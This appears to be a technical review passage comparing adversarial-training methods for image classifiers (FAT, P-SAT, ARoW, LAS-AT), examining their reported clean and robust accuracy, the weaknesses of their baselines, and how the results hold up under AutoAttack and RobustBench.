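Nearly every batch of 128 images contains at least one that needs all ten steps. If each image independently has a 5% chance of needing all ten, only about one batch in 700 finishes early.

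Suppose half the images in a batch of 128 go through all ten steps and the other half stop after three. The code reports an average of 6.5 passes per image. It actually computes 1,024 image gradients, including those for the update and one uncounted last gradient for each image that stops early. Standard training computes 1,408. If the time for a pass is proportional to the number of images in it, training takes 27% less time. If a pass over 64 images takes as long as one over 128, training takes just as long as before. A large network is more likely to keep a GPU busy with a small batch, so it should benefit more.

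The code also adds some overhead by checking each image's prediction in a separate Python comparison, up to 1,280 times per batch. Every comparison makes the processor wait for the GPU. Plain FAT also runs the clean images through the network once before the attack, although only FAT for TRADES uses the result in the attack.

The code logs the time each epoch takes, but Zhang, Xu and colleagues published only the pass counts. In an independent comparison, Wang and colleagues found that FAT for TRADES was about as robust as TRADES and took half the training time. Plain FAT was also fast, but substantially less robust.

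### Training with a larger budget

If cross-over mixture harms training, a larger training budget should increase the harm. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with budgets from 0.03 (about 8/255) to 0.15 (about 38/255). They compared standard adversarial training with FAT at τ = 0, 1 and 3. Every attack had at most ten steps, with a step size of one tenth of the budget.

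FAT had higher clean accuracy at every training budget, and its lead widened as the budget grew. Under PGD attacks with a test budget of 8/255, the accuracy of standard adversarial training rose slightly with the training budget at first, then dropped sharply above about 0.06. FAT remained robust at larger budgets, although with τ = 3 it declined above 0.09. The pattern was the same on SVHN at smaller budgets, with standard adversarial training failing above about 0.03. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also report that the advantage held with the eight-layer network, with FAT for TRADES and with attacks of up to 20 steps.

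Among the FAT models, τ = 0 gave the highest clean accuracy and the lowest robust accuracy. Raising τ to 1 made the models more robust and slightly less accurate on clean images. At these low values, τ controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, much as the weight in TRADES does.

The failure at τ = 3 fits the paper's explanation that overshooting the decision boundary harms training. Step size grows with the budget, so at a budget of 0.15, three extra steps can move a pixel by 0.045, which is more than the full budget of 0.031 in ordinary CIFAR-10 experiments.

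These results show that early stopping can prevent training from failing at large budgets. They are less informative about the usual budget of 8/255, at which standard training works. The experiment also does not show whether a simpler remedy, such as raising the budget gradually during standard training, would work as well. Zhang, Xu and colleagues suggest enlarging the budget as training proceeds, but only as an addition to FAT.

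The friendly adversarial training (FAT) paper acknowledges that the gains do not extend to the CW attack. With training budgets above about 0.075, both standard adversarial training and FAT performed poorly under CW, even where accuracy under PGD was rising. The paper attributes this to CW following the gradient of a different loss and so finding different adversarial examples. A model trained on more PGD examples may resist PGD better and still be vulnerable to CW.

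That explanation is plausible, but it means the improvement under PGD was not an improvement in robustness. Accuracy under each attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lower figure is the tighter bound. If PGD accuracy rises from 45% to 50% while CW accuracy falls from 44% to 40%, the upper bound on robust accuracy drops by four points.

### FAT on WRN-32-10

The main experiments use WideResNets on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy in percent on WRN-32-10, with a test budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). The FAT figures are medians over five runs, and dashes mark results the paper does not give.

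| Training | Training budget | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 8/255 | 87.30 | 45.80 | – | 46.80 |
| DAT | 8/255 | 85.03 | 48.70 | – | 47.27 |
| FAT | 8/255 | 89.34 | 46.13 | 45.31 | 46.82 |
| FAT | 16/255 | 87.00 | 49.86 | 49.56 | 48.65 |

With a training budget of 8/255, FAT was 2.0 points more accurate on clean images than Mądry and colleagues' model and equally robust. Its 0.33-point lead under PGD-20 was smaller than the standard deviation between runs (0.41). With a budget of 16/255, FAT led their model by 4.1 points under PGD-20 and 1.9 under CW, but was 0.3 points less accurate on clean images.

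Compared with DAT, FAT at 8/255 gained 4.3 points on clean images and lost 2.6 under PGD-20. At 16/255, it beat DAT by one to two points on every measure reported for both. This is the clearest win in the table, although DAT trained with half the perturbation budget.

### FAT for TRADES and FAT for MART

Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared the combined methods with TRADES and MART on WRN-34-10. The penalty weight β is 6 in all the MART rows. The figures for the FAT versions are medians over three runs.

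| Training | Training budget | Clean | PGD-20 | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 1 | 8/255 | 88.64 | 49.14 | – |
| FAT for TRADES, β = 1 | 8/255 | 89.94 | 49.70 | 49.35 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 8/255 | 84.92 | 56.61 | 54.47 |
| FAT for TRADES, β = 6 | 8/255 | 86.60 | 55.98 | 54.29 |
| FAT for TRADES, β = 6 | 16/255 | 84.39 | 57.12 | 54.36 |
| MART | 8/255 | 83.62 | 58.24 | 53.67 |
| FAT for MART | 8/255 | 86.40 | 57.89 | 52.28 |
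| FAT for MART | 16/255 | 84.39 | 59.13 | 52.85 |

The TRADES and MART rows are not directly comparable, because the attacks on the MART models started from a random point and those on the TRADES models did not. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues retested the released TRADES model with a random start, its accuracy rose from 61.06% to 67.00% under FGSM and from 56.61% to 57.18% under PGD-20.

With β = 6 and a training budget of 8/255, FAT for TRADES gained 1.7 points of accuracy on clean images and lost 0.6 points under PGD-20. The retest lists its clean accuracy as 86.38% instead of 86.60%, which reduces the gain to 1.5 points, although changing the attack can't affect accuracy on clean images. With a budget of 16/255, the method gained 0.5 points under PGD-20 and lost 0.5 points on clean images.

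Despite its small loss of robustness, FAT for TRADES appears to improve on the tradeoff that β already controls. In the two TRADES rows, lowering β from 6 to 1 raises clean accuracy by 3.7 points and lowers accuracy under PGD-20 by 7.5 points. As a rough comparison, a straight line between those two models gives about 53.2% under PGD-20 at a clean accuracy of 86.60%, where FAT for TRADES reached 55.98%.

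The published figures therefore suggest that early stopping does better than a lower β. The real tradeoff curve may lie above the straight line, which would make the advantage smaller than 2.7 points. The model trained at 16/255 shows no such advantage. If the line continued beyond β = 6, giving up 0.5 points of clean accuracy would add about one point under PGD-20, and FAT for TRADES gained only half of that.

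With β = 1, FAT for TRADES raised accuracy by 1.3 points on clean images and 0.6 points under PGD-20. This is the only comparison with TRADES or MART at the same training budget in which neither accuracy fell. But the robustness gain is again smaller than the standard deviation between runs (0.65), and there is no CW result for TRADES at this setting.

Doubling the perturbation budget affects only the images on which the attack runs for more than four steps, and these are mostly the images on which the model already resists attack best. FAT for TRADES starts the attack almost at the clean image, so an attack that stops within four steps stays inside the smaller budget and ends at the same image under both budgets.

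The results for MART depend most on the choice of evaluation attack. With a training budget of 8/255, FAT for MART scored 2.8 points higher than MART on clean images, but 0.35 points lower under PGD-20 and 1.4 points lower under CW. At 16/255, it scored 0.8 points higher on clean images and 0.9 points higher under PGD-20, but 0.8 points lower under CW.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also trained the larger WRN-58-10. FAT for TRADES reached 87.09% accuracy on clean images, 57.17% under PGD-20 and 55.43% under CW, with a training budget of 8/255 and a random start in the tests. This is better than the released TRADES model, but without a TRADES baseline of the same size, the effect of early stopping can't be separated from that of the deeper network. FAT for MART on WRN-58-10 reached at most 53.01% under CW, below the 53.67% that ordinary MART reached on the smaller network.

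### Problems with the baselines

In the WRN-32-10 table, the figures for Mądry and colleagues, CAT and DAT come from the DAT paper. The TRADES figures come from the TRADES paper, except in the retest of the released model, and the MART figures come from a test of a released model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues matched the test settings but did not retrain any of these baselines with their own learning rates, number of epochs and other training settings. The differences in the tables could therefore be partly due to different training settings.

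The 45.80% for standard adversarial training is a particularly weak baseline. Wang and colleagues trained a much smaller ResNet-18 with ordinary PGD, and it reached 49.03% under PGD-100. That is close to the 49.56% of FAT's more robust WRN-32-10 model, though the ResNet-18's clean accuracy was about seven points lower. Retraining the WRN-32-10 baseline would show how much of FAT's four-point gain over Mądry and colleagues comes from early stopping.

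The choice of checkpoint adds to the uncertainty, since the borrowed baselines may not have been selected by the same rule as FAT. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report FAT and FAT for TRADES at the last epoch, which avoids selecting a favourable checkpoint on the test images but, because of robust overfitting, may understate the robustness FAT can reach.

FAT also had a choice of two training budgets, while each baseline had one. This matters because in the ResNet-18 experiment, standard training too gained some PGD robustness from a slightly larger budget. FAT has the best figure in every column of the repository's WRN-32-10 table, but those figures come from two different models. The model trained at 8/255 has the best clean accuracy, and the one trained at 16/255 has the best robust accuracies.

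Running the official code with early stopping turned off would supply the missing baselines, but the repository's command for this doesn't work as intended. It sets τ to 10 and passes "False" to the option that controls the τ schedule, but the code converts this string with Python's `bool` function. As paul.j3 (2014), a contributor to Python's issue tracker, explained, `bool` turns every non-empty string into `True`.

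The schedule therefore stays on and overrides the value of 10, so the command runs FAT with τ rising from 0 to 2 instead of standard adversarial training. A researcher who used it as a baseline would be comparing FAT with itself. The error does not affect the published WideResNet tables, because their baselines came from elsewhere.

None of the tables includes AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in the same year as FAT. PGD-20, PGD-100 and CW all follow the model's gradients, and none of them targets each wrong class in turn. The MART results show that changing only the attack's loss function can turn a small gain into a drop. FAT for TRADES and TRADES differ in robustness by about half a point, so a stronger attack could easily reverse their order.

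### The claim about natural generalization

In Zhang, Xu and colleagues' results, FAT recovered roughly a quarter of the 7.9 points of clean accuracy that Mądry and colleagues' wide network lost through adversarial training, at about the same robustness. The remaining loss contradicts the paper's conclusion, taken literally, that robustness "can indeed be achieved without compromising the natural generalization" (accuracy on clean images).

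The results for τ also conflict with the claim. Models trained with τ = 0 were the most accurate on clean images and the least robust. Zhang, Xu and colleagues themselves describe τ as a way to manage the tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy. The evidence better supports the more modest claim that stopping the attack early gives a better tradeoff under PGD than running it to the end, by one to three points of clean accuracy on large networks, if the borrowed baselines are fair.

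## Other rules for choosing attack strength example by example

FAT ends the attack on an image a set number of steps after the model first misclassifies it. Adversarial training with early stopping (ATES) ends it when the model's probability for a wrong class exceeds that for the correct class by a set margin. LAS-AT trains a second network to choose the attack's settings for each image. The ATES and LAS-AT experiments used AutoAttack, which the FAT experiments did not. The final version of ATES raised clean accuracy by 0.7 to 6.1 percentage points over standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and robust accuracy changed by one point or less. LAS-AT raised both clean and robust accuracy by one to two points for a large network on CIFAR-10, but it used attacks that became very strong late in training.

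### Stopping at a probability gap

Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Progressive Hardening*, proposed ATES a month after FAT and independently of it. They wanted to recover clean accuracy and to keep the model from predicting the same class for every image, a failure that large budgets can cause. ATES limits how difficult training examples can be and stops PGD on each image at that limit.

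The final version of the paper, from 2021, calls the method P-SAT and measures difficulty by the gap between two of the model's output probabilities:

$$\psi(x')=\max_{k\neq y}p_k(x')-p_y(x')$$

The gap lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when the model misclassifies the image. PGD keeps taking steps until the gap exceeds a limit κ.

P-SAT raises the limit during training. One schedule for CIFAR-10 increases κ linearly from 0 to 1 between epochs 30 and 70 of 100, and others raise it in three jumps. At κ = 0, PGD stops at the first misclassified image, as in the mildest form of FAT (τ = 0). At κ = 1, the gap can never exceed the limit, so every image, however fragile, receives the full attack, as in standard adversarial training.

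In the three-pixel example from the first section, the gap is −0.91 on the clean image and −0.72, −0.29, 0.29 and 0.72 after steps 1 to 4. The attack stops at step 3 with κ = 0, but takes step 4 with κ = 1/3 because the gap of 0.29 is still below 1/3.

Unlike FAT's τ, κ sets the same margin for every image. With two classes, the limit on the gap is also a limit on the loss, and the inner problem becomes

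$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\min\big\{L(\theta,x+\delta,y),\,-\log\tfrac{1-\kappa}{2}\big\}$$

Sitawarin and colleagues proved that early-stopped PGD solves this problem, provided the search succeeds. If no image in the budget reaches the cap, PGD runs to the ordinary maximum. If some images do reach it, they all count equally, so PGD can stop at the first one it finds.

For images that the model classifies correctly when clean, this is the same capped loss as in FAT's min-min objective. FAT's cap is log(1 + e^ρ), and the two agree when κ = (e^ρ − 1)/(e^ρ + 1), so ρ = 0.5 corresponds to κ = 0.24. FAT arrives at this two-class objective by minimizing the loss among misclassified images, while P-SAT maximizes the loss under a limit. With more than two classes, the cap varies from image to image, and P-SAT's stopping rule is only a heuristic.

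### What P-SAT gained

Sitawarin and colleagues trained every method themselves and kept the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on validation images. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in percent for a small network (PreAct-ResNet-20) and a large one (WRN-34-10), under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Small, clean | Small, AutoAttack | Large, clean | Large, AutoAttack |
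|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 80.67 | 45.19 | 86.18 | 49.72 |
| TRADES | 80.50 | 45.77 | 88.08 | 45.83 |
| DAT | 81.83 | 42.97 | 86.72 | 45.38 |
| H-SAT | 81.85 | 44.88 | 85.56 | 47.25 |
| P-SAT | 83.99 | 44.54 | 86.84 | 50.75 |

On the small network, P-SAT gained 3.3 points over standard training on clean images but lost 0.7 under AutoAttack. On the large network, it gained 0.7 points on clean images and 1.0 under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, it gained 6.1 points of clean accuracy on the small network and 2.2 on the large one, without losing robustness on either.

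These comparisons are fairer than FAT's WideResNet tables, which used borrowed baselines, but they include no measure of variation between runs, so a one-point difference could be chance. Sitawarin and colleagues also adjusted the schedule for κ to suit each network, after finding that the large one did better with earlier increases, whereas standard training has no such schedule to adjust.

H-SAT, the paper's second method, measures difficulty by how sharply the loss curves as the model's weights change. Computing this exactly would be too slow, so H-SAT estimates it from the loss a short distance along the gradient. At each PGD step, it alters only the images in the batch with the lowest estimated curvature. The share of images it alters rises from 80% to 100% by epoch 30 under the linear schedule. H-SAT took about 50% longer than standard training, yet on the large CIFAR-10 network it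 was worse on both clean and attacked images. P-SAT was slightly faster than standard training.

The biggest differences appeared at larger budgets. On Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes with larger photographs than CIFAR-10, standard training with a budget of 16/255 reached 49.10% clean accuracy and 28.00% under AutoAttack, while P-SAT reached 72.20% and 31.25%. On MNIST with a budget of 0.45, standard training failed and gave the same output for every image. Sitawarin and colleagues could not fix this by changing the optimizer, learning rate or random seed. P-SAT reached 97.87% on clean images and 58.50% under attack. DAT had almost the same clean accuracy and reached 65.71% under attack.

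On CIFAR-10, the large-budget results look more like an ordinary tradeoff. At 24/255, P-SAT gained 10.9 points on clean images over standard training but lost 3.0 points under AutoAttack. Sitawarin and colleagues count this as an improvement because they rank methods by the sum of the two accuracies, though they grant that other measures are possible. The sum is a poor guide at such budgets, because a network with 92% clean accuracy and no robustness would score 92, well above P-SAT's 64.8.

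### Early stopping with a weighted penalty

*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* tested adding early stopping to two other training losses. It used the PGD-K-τ attack with τ fixed at 2 throughout training. The paper attributes this value to FAT, although FAT for TRADES raised τ from 0 to 3 in its main experiments.

One of the two losses was TRADES. The other was the paper's own method, anti-robust weighted regularization (ARoW), which multiplies a TRADES-style penalty by a weight that is largest on fragile images:

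$$L_{\mathrm{LS}}(x,y)+2\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\,\big(1-p_y(x')\big)$$

The first term is cross-entropy on the clean image with label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others. A larger λ favours robustness over clean accuracy. The table gives results in percent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a test budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
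|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.41 | 52.68 | 49.63 |
| TRADES, early-stopped attack | 82.96 | 52.76 | 49.83 |
| ARoW, λ = 5 | 82.53 | 55.08 | 51.33 |
| ARoW, λ = 3 | 84.65 | 54.23 | 50.11 |
| ARoW, λ = 2.5 | 85.30 | 53.80 | 49.66 |
| ARoW, early-stopped attack | 86.21 | 53.37 | 50.07 |

For TRADES, early stopping raised clean accuracy by 0.6 points. The 0.2-point gain under AutoAttack is smaller than the standard error of either figure. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) had also found that stopping the training attack early can improve clean accuracy at comparable robustness, though it measured robustness with PGD-10.

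ARoW changed much more. The early-stopped version gained 3.7 points on clean images and lost 1.3 under AutoAttack compared with the λ = 5 model. Some of that shift is what a lower λ would produce, because a less altered image reduces the penalty by shrinking both the divergence and its weight. In the three-pixel example, training on the image from step 3 instead of step 4 cuts the TRADES penalty by about half and the ARoW penalty by nearly two thirds.

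Ordinary ARoW at λ = 3 is a better comparison because it is as robust as the early-stopped version under AutoAttack. Relative to that model, early stopping gained 1.6 points on clean images but lost 0.9 points under PGD-20. The 1.6-point gain is only a rough estimate, because the paper doesn't give the λ used for the early-stopped version and all checkpoints were chosen by PGD-10 accuracy on the test images.

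### Learning the attack's settings

*LAS-AT* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), short for "learnable attack strategy", replaces the hand-written rule with a learned one. A second network takes each clean image and outputs probabilities for three PGD settings: a budget from 3 to 15 on the 0 to 255 scale, a step size from 1 to 6, and between 3 and 15 steps. The method samples one combination from these probabilities, attacks the image with it and trains the classifier on the result. The number of steps is fixed before the attack starts, so a misclassification does not stop it.

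Training the second network requires a score for each choice of settings. Let x′ be the image that the chosen attack produces, and let θ′ be the classifier's parameters after one trial update on x′. PGD-10 with a budget of 8 then attacks the updated classifier and produces x″. The score is

$$L(\theta,x',y)-2L(\theta',x'',y)-4L(\theta',x,y)$$

The first term rewards attacks that raise the current classifier's loss. The second rewards attacks that leave the updated classifier with a low loss on standard adversarial examples, and the third does the same for clean images. PGD's settings have no usable gradient, so Jia and colleagues used REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that makes high-scoring choices more likely. Training a ResNet-18 took 365 minutes, compared with 261 for standard adversarial training.

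Jia and colleagues plotted the budgets the second network set during training. At first they covered the whole range from 3 to 15. The share of small budgets then fell, and by the late stages a few large values dominated. Without a hand-made schedule, attack strength therefore rose as it does in CAT, DAT and FAT. But the early attacks were a mixture of weak and strong, and the largest allowed budget was almost twice the test budget of 8.

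This pattern is weaker support for a curriculum than it may seem. A larger budget lets the attack raise the loss further, so the first term of the score favours large budgets whether or not they help the classifier. The other two terms counteract this, but Jia and colleagues did not plot the budgets without those terms.

LAS-AT works with several training losses. The next table compares fixed and learned attacks for WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10. Values are in percent, and AutoAttack is run at 8/255. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) also perturbs the model's weights during training.

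| Loss | Clean, fixed | Clean, learned | AutoAttack, fixed | AutoAttack, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.17 | 86.23 | 51.69 | 53.58 |
| TRADES | 85.72 | 85.24 | 53.40 | 54.15 |
| AWP | 85.57 | 87.74 | 53.90 | 55.52 |

Learned attacks improved robustness with all three losses and improved clean accuracy with two of them. They gave more robust models than a random search over the same settings, so the range of options alone doesn't explain the gain. Jia and colleagues did not report results for a fixed attack with a larger budget, which would show how much the strong attacks late in training contributed.

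Their baselines were also stronger than those P-SAT was compared with. On the same architecture, standard training reached 51.69% under AutoAttack, while Sitawarin and colleagues reported 49.72% for standard training and 50.75% for P-SAT. TRADES reached 53.40%, compared with 45.83% in Sitawarin and colleagues' experiments. Differences in how two groups train with the same method can evidently exceed the gain from early stopping.

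The same problem affects Jia and colleagues' comparison with CAT, DAT and FAT. They report 55.61% accuracy for LAS-AT under PGD-20, against 49.86% for FAT and 45.80% for Mądry and colleagues' model. But the figures for the older methods come from the FAT paper, and Jia and colleagues' own standard adversarial training reached 55.08%. Most of the lead over the older models may therefore come from better training settings. The FAT row is also unreliable, because it pairs 87.97% clean accuracy with robust accuracies that the FAT paper reports for a model with 87.00% clean accuracy.

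### Newer variants

*Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) used weak early attacks to save computation. It introduced Spiking-PGD, which skips part of the computation in PGD's steps, with a threshold controlling how much. During adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the threshold decays exponentially to zero, so early attacks are imprecise but take less computation, and later ones approach ordinary PGD. With a decay rate of 2.0, the method nearly matched the best clean and robust accuracy of standard training with under 30% of the computation. Weakening the early attacks did not raise clean accuracy, which suggests that a gradual start may not be enough to produce FAT's gains.

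Umrajkar, who applied DAT's convergence measure to fine-tuning CLIP, also described a general version for any iterative attack. It starts with the weakest setting, such as a single PGD step, and computes FOSC for the result. If FOSC is above the current threshold, it raises the setting and runs the attack again. For PGD, trying every length from one to ten steps could take 55 steps in total, because each attack starts from scratch, whereas DAT continues the same attack and needs ten. The threshold follows a fixed timetable, as in DAT, and does not depend on how robust the model has become, although Umrajkar writes that the procedure never exposes the model to attacks too strong for its current robustness.

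Stopping PGD early does not always weaken it. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) stop the attack when it enters a cycle. With a fixed step size, PGD can return to an image it has already visited and then repeat the same steps forever. Stopping there gives exactly the same estimate of robustness in less time. They designed the rule for evaluating models, where a friendly attack would be useless.

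A curriculum can also keep the attack at full strength and change the order of the examples. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026) does this in dataset distillation, which compresses a training set into a small synthetic one. It runs a strong PGD attack on the images, ranks the results by margin (how close each is to being misclassified, or how far past that point it is), and builds each epoch's batches in that order. It aims to spend the most effort on the examples with the smallest margins, the kind of images on which FAT shortens the attack.

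## Whether the gains survive standardized evaluation

Under standardized evaluation, FAT keeps its gain in clean accuracy but is less robust than standard adversarial training. In controlled tests on CIFAR-10, stopping the training attack early raised clean accuracy by two to four percentage points and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by two to three. Accuracy under PGD fell much less, which is why the loss did not show in the original experiments. Researchers have since found better settings for standard adversarial training and TRADES that let both match or beat the released FAT and ATES models.

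### The released models on RobustBench

Croce and Hein's main AutoAttack results include none of the schemes that weaken the training attack. The RobustBench leaderboard that Croce and colleagues published in 2021 includes one FAT model and one ATES model for CIFAR-10. The table compares them with the conventional methods, with accuracies in percent.

| Model | Network | Test budget | Clean | Claimed robust | AutoAttack |
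|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | 8/255 | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.04 |
| TRADES | WRN-34-10 | 0.031 | 84.92 | 56.43 | 53.08 |
| FAT | WRN-34-10 | 8/255 | 84.52 | 57.12 | 53.51 |
| ATES (P-SAT) | WRN-34-10 | 8/255 | 86.84 | 50.75 | 50.72 |
| Standard, early checkpoint | WRN-34-20 | 8/255 | 85.34 | 58 | 53.42 |
| MART, extra data | WRN-28-10 | 8/255 | 87.50 | – | 56.29 |

The claimed figures for Mądry and colleagues, TRADES and the early checkpoint come from Croce and Hein. The first two differ slightly from the PGD-20 figures given earlier (45.80% and 56.61%). Sitawarin and colleagues had already evaluated ATES with AutoAttack, so RobustBench reproduced their result.

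RobustBench does not state which version of FAT it scored. The model is a WRN-34-10, and basic FAT used a WRN-32-10, so it must be FAT for TRADES or FAT for MART. Its clean accuracy of 84.52% is close to the 84.39% that Zhang, Xu and colleagues reported for both methods with a training budget of 16/255. FAT for MART reached only 52.85% under CW, and AutoAttack normally lowers accuracy further, so that version is unlikely to have scored 53.51% under AutoAttack. The model is therefore probably FAT for TRADES, trained at 16/255, and the 57.12% in the table is that method's median PGD-20 accuracy over three runs.

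If so, the leaderboard never tested FAT's main claim. Compared with TRADES, this model is 0.4 points less accurate on clean images and 0.4 points more accurate under AutoAttack. The versions with higher clean accuracy were trained at 8/255, and none of them has a leaderboard score.

The gap of 0.4 points is too large to be noise in the evaluation. When Croce and colleagues repeated AutoAttack with four random seeds, the standard deviations for their two CIFAR models under this kind of attack were below 0.02 points. Retraining causes more variation, up to 0.24 points between runs of TRADES in one later study. FAT also faced a marginally stronger attack than TRADES, because its test budget of 8/255 (about 0.0314) was slightly larger.

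Several schemes have no RobustBench score at all:

- **Basic FAT and FAT for MART.** Neither appears on the 2021 leaderboard. The only MART model there used extra training data and a different network, so it is no baseline for FAT for MART.
- **DAT.** The original models are absent. The AutoAttack results in the previous section are for a version that Sitawarin and colleagues trained.
- **CAT.** RobustBench excludes models with zero gradients, including those that quantize their inputs. Croce and colleagues add that they know of no defence relying solely on zero gradients that achieves competitive robustness.

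On the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, ATES scores 62.82% clean accuracy and 24.57% under AutoAttack. Another method on the same network reached 70.25% and 27.16%, so ATES was outperformed on both measures there too.

### A modest drop or a collapse

Almost every model loses accuracy under AutoAttack, so the useful measure is the size of the loss. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255, fifteen lost less than six points, one gained 0.03, and the other nine lost between 11.5 and 40. No model lost between 6 and 11.5 points, which makes it easy to distinguish an ordinary correction from a collapse in accuracy.

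FAT's drop of about 3.6 points is an ordinary correction. TRADES, its proper baseline, dropped 3.4 points from the figure Croce and Hein list, or 3.5 from its published PGD-20 accuracy. For the released models, then, FAT's reported robustness was overstated by about as much as that of TRADES.

The two kinds of drop also differ under the individual attacks in the ensemble. The first section's example, one of the collapsed models, was 27 points more accurate under APGD-CE than under targeted APGD-DLR. For TRADES, the gap was 2.2 points. The gap was similarly small for FAT for TRADES, which scored 57.12% under PGD-20 and 54.36% under CW. Replacing cross-entropy with a margin loss therefore accounts for about three quarters of its drop to 53.51% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack's other improvements account for the rest, which is less than a point.

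However, the FAT model in this comparison trained with twice the usual budget, and its τ rose to 3. Both changes bring the training attack closer to full strength, so the model is weak evidence of how a shorter attack affects robustness. Measuring that effect requires models that differ only in the training attack.

### Early stopping with everything else fixed

Tianyu Pang and colleagues ran that experiment in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*. They trained a ResNet-18 and a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training, then added FAT's stopping rule. Each run lasted 110 epochs with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ (a penalty that keeps the network's weights small). The perturbation budget was 8/255 and the PGD step size was 2/255. For each run, they reported the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy.

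The experiments used three schedules for τ, each raising it by one step at two points in training. If τ starts at 0, as in FAT, it ends at 2. The first row of the table shows standard training with the full attack, and all figures are percentages.

| Epochs at which τ rises | ResNet-18: clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | WRN-34-10: clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
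| 40 and 70 | 86.52 | 52.65 | 46.60 | 88.29 | 56.06 | 50.19 |
| 40 and 100 | 86.56 | 53.22 | 46.04 | 88.25 | 55.49 | 49.44 |
| 60 and 100 | 85.67 | 52.90 | 45.96 | 88.81 | 56.41 | 49.81 |

Early stopping raised clean accuracy by three to four points on the small network and by 2.2 to 2.7 on the large one, at least as much as Zhang, Xu and colleagues claimed. Accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 0.2 to 1.1 points, a small enough drop that one could reasonably call the robustness comparable.

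Under AutoAttack, early stopping lowered robust accuracy by 1.9 to 2.8 points. On the large network with the first schedule, for example, 222 more of the 10,000 test images were classified correctly when clean, but 200 fewer withstood attack.

In these runs, unlike with the released models, FAT's robust accuracy dropped further than its baseline's. Going from PGD-10 to AutoAttack, the standard ResNet-18 lost 5.1 points and the early-stopped versions lost six to seven. On the WRN-34-10, the losses were 4.4 points for standard training and 5.9 to 6.6 with early stopping. The extra drop of one to two points is small, but it is about as large as the whole advantage claimed for FAT on large networks.

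Pang and colleagues don't report repeated runs for these rows, and selecting checkpoints by PGD-10 accuracy may favour checkpoints whose robustness PGD-10 overstates. They also didn't try values of τ above 2, which should recover some robustness and lose some clean accuracy. But on each of the three measures, all six early-stopped models changed in the same direction, and their losses under AutoAttack are several times the variation Pang and colleagues measured between runs of TRADES.

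*Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training* (2022) reports the same pattern with a different rule. One variant keeps the maximum budget at 8/255 but weakens the attack on images that are easy to attack, using a minimum adversarial loss of 1.5. At that loss, the model gives the correct class a probability of about 22%. With both standard adversarial training and AWP, clean accuracy rose significantly and PGD accuracy held, but AutoAttack accuracy fell. Another variant raised both the maximum budget and the minimum loss, and improved AutoAttack accuracy.

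### Starting with a small budget

Pang and colleagues also tested raising the perturbation budget linearly from zero to 8/255 over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs, then training at the full budget. Like CAT, this method starts with weak attacks, but CAT increases the number of attack steps and keeps the budget fixed.

| Warm-up | ResNet-18: clean | AutoAttack | WRN-34-10: clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
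| None | 82.52 | 48.51 | 86.07 | 52.19 |
| 10 epochs | 82.64 | 48.44 | 86.66 | 51.88 |
| 15 epochs | 82.75 | 48.17 | 86.43 | 52.06 |
| 20 epochs | 82.78 | 48.48 | 86.73 | 51.70 |

The effect was small. Clean accuracy rose by at most 0.7 points, and AutoAttack accuracy fell by at most 0.5 points. Warming up the learning rate made just as little difference.

So using a weak attack for the first tenth or fifth of training has little effect on the final model, whereas FAT keeps its attack on fragile images short throughout training. The result counts against the idea that an easy start is valuable in itself, at least at a budget where standard training already works. It does not cover longer curricula such as CAT, which spends many epochs on each attack strength. Nobody appears to have tested that schedule under AutoAttack with the other settings fixed.

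### The baseline FAT had to beat

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, published in the same month as FAT, showed how weak FAT's 45.80% baseline was. Rice and colleagues repeated standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Accuracy under PGD-10 peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training.

TRADES reported 56.6% accuracy under the same kind of attack. When Rice and colleagues reran it, accuracy was 55.9% at the best checkpoint and only 49.4% at the end of training. Much of its original lead came from stopping training at the right time. Rice and colleagues chose the best checkpoints on the test set, which somewhat inflates all the peak figures but does not explain the drop by the end of training.

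Their released model uses a WRN-34-20, which is twice as wide as the FAT model's network. It matches FAT under AutoAttack (53.42% against 53.51%) and is 0.8 points more accurate on clean images. The wider network makes this comparison uneven, but Pang and colleagues ran the missing baseline on a WRN-34-10. The next table shows how their results for standard training changed when only weight decay varied.

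| Standard training, WRN-34-10 | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 85.87 | 49.45 | 46.43 |
| Weight decay 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 |
| Weight decay 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |

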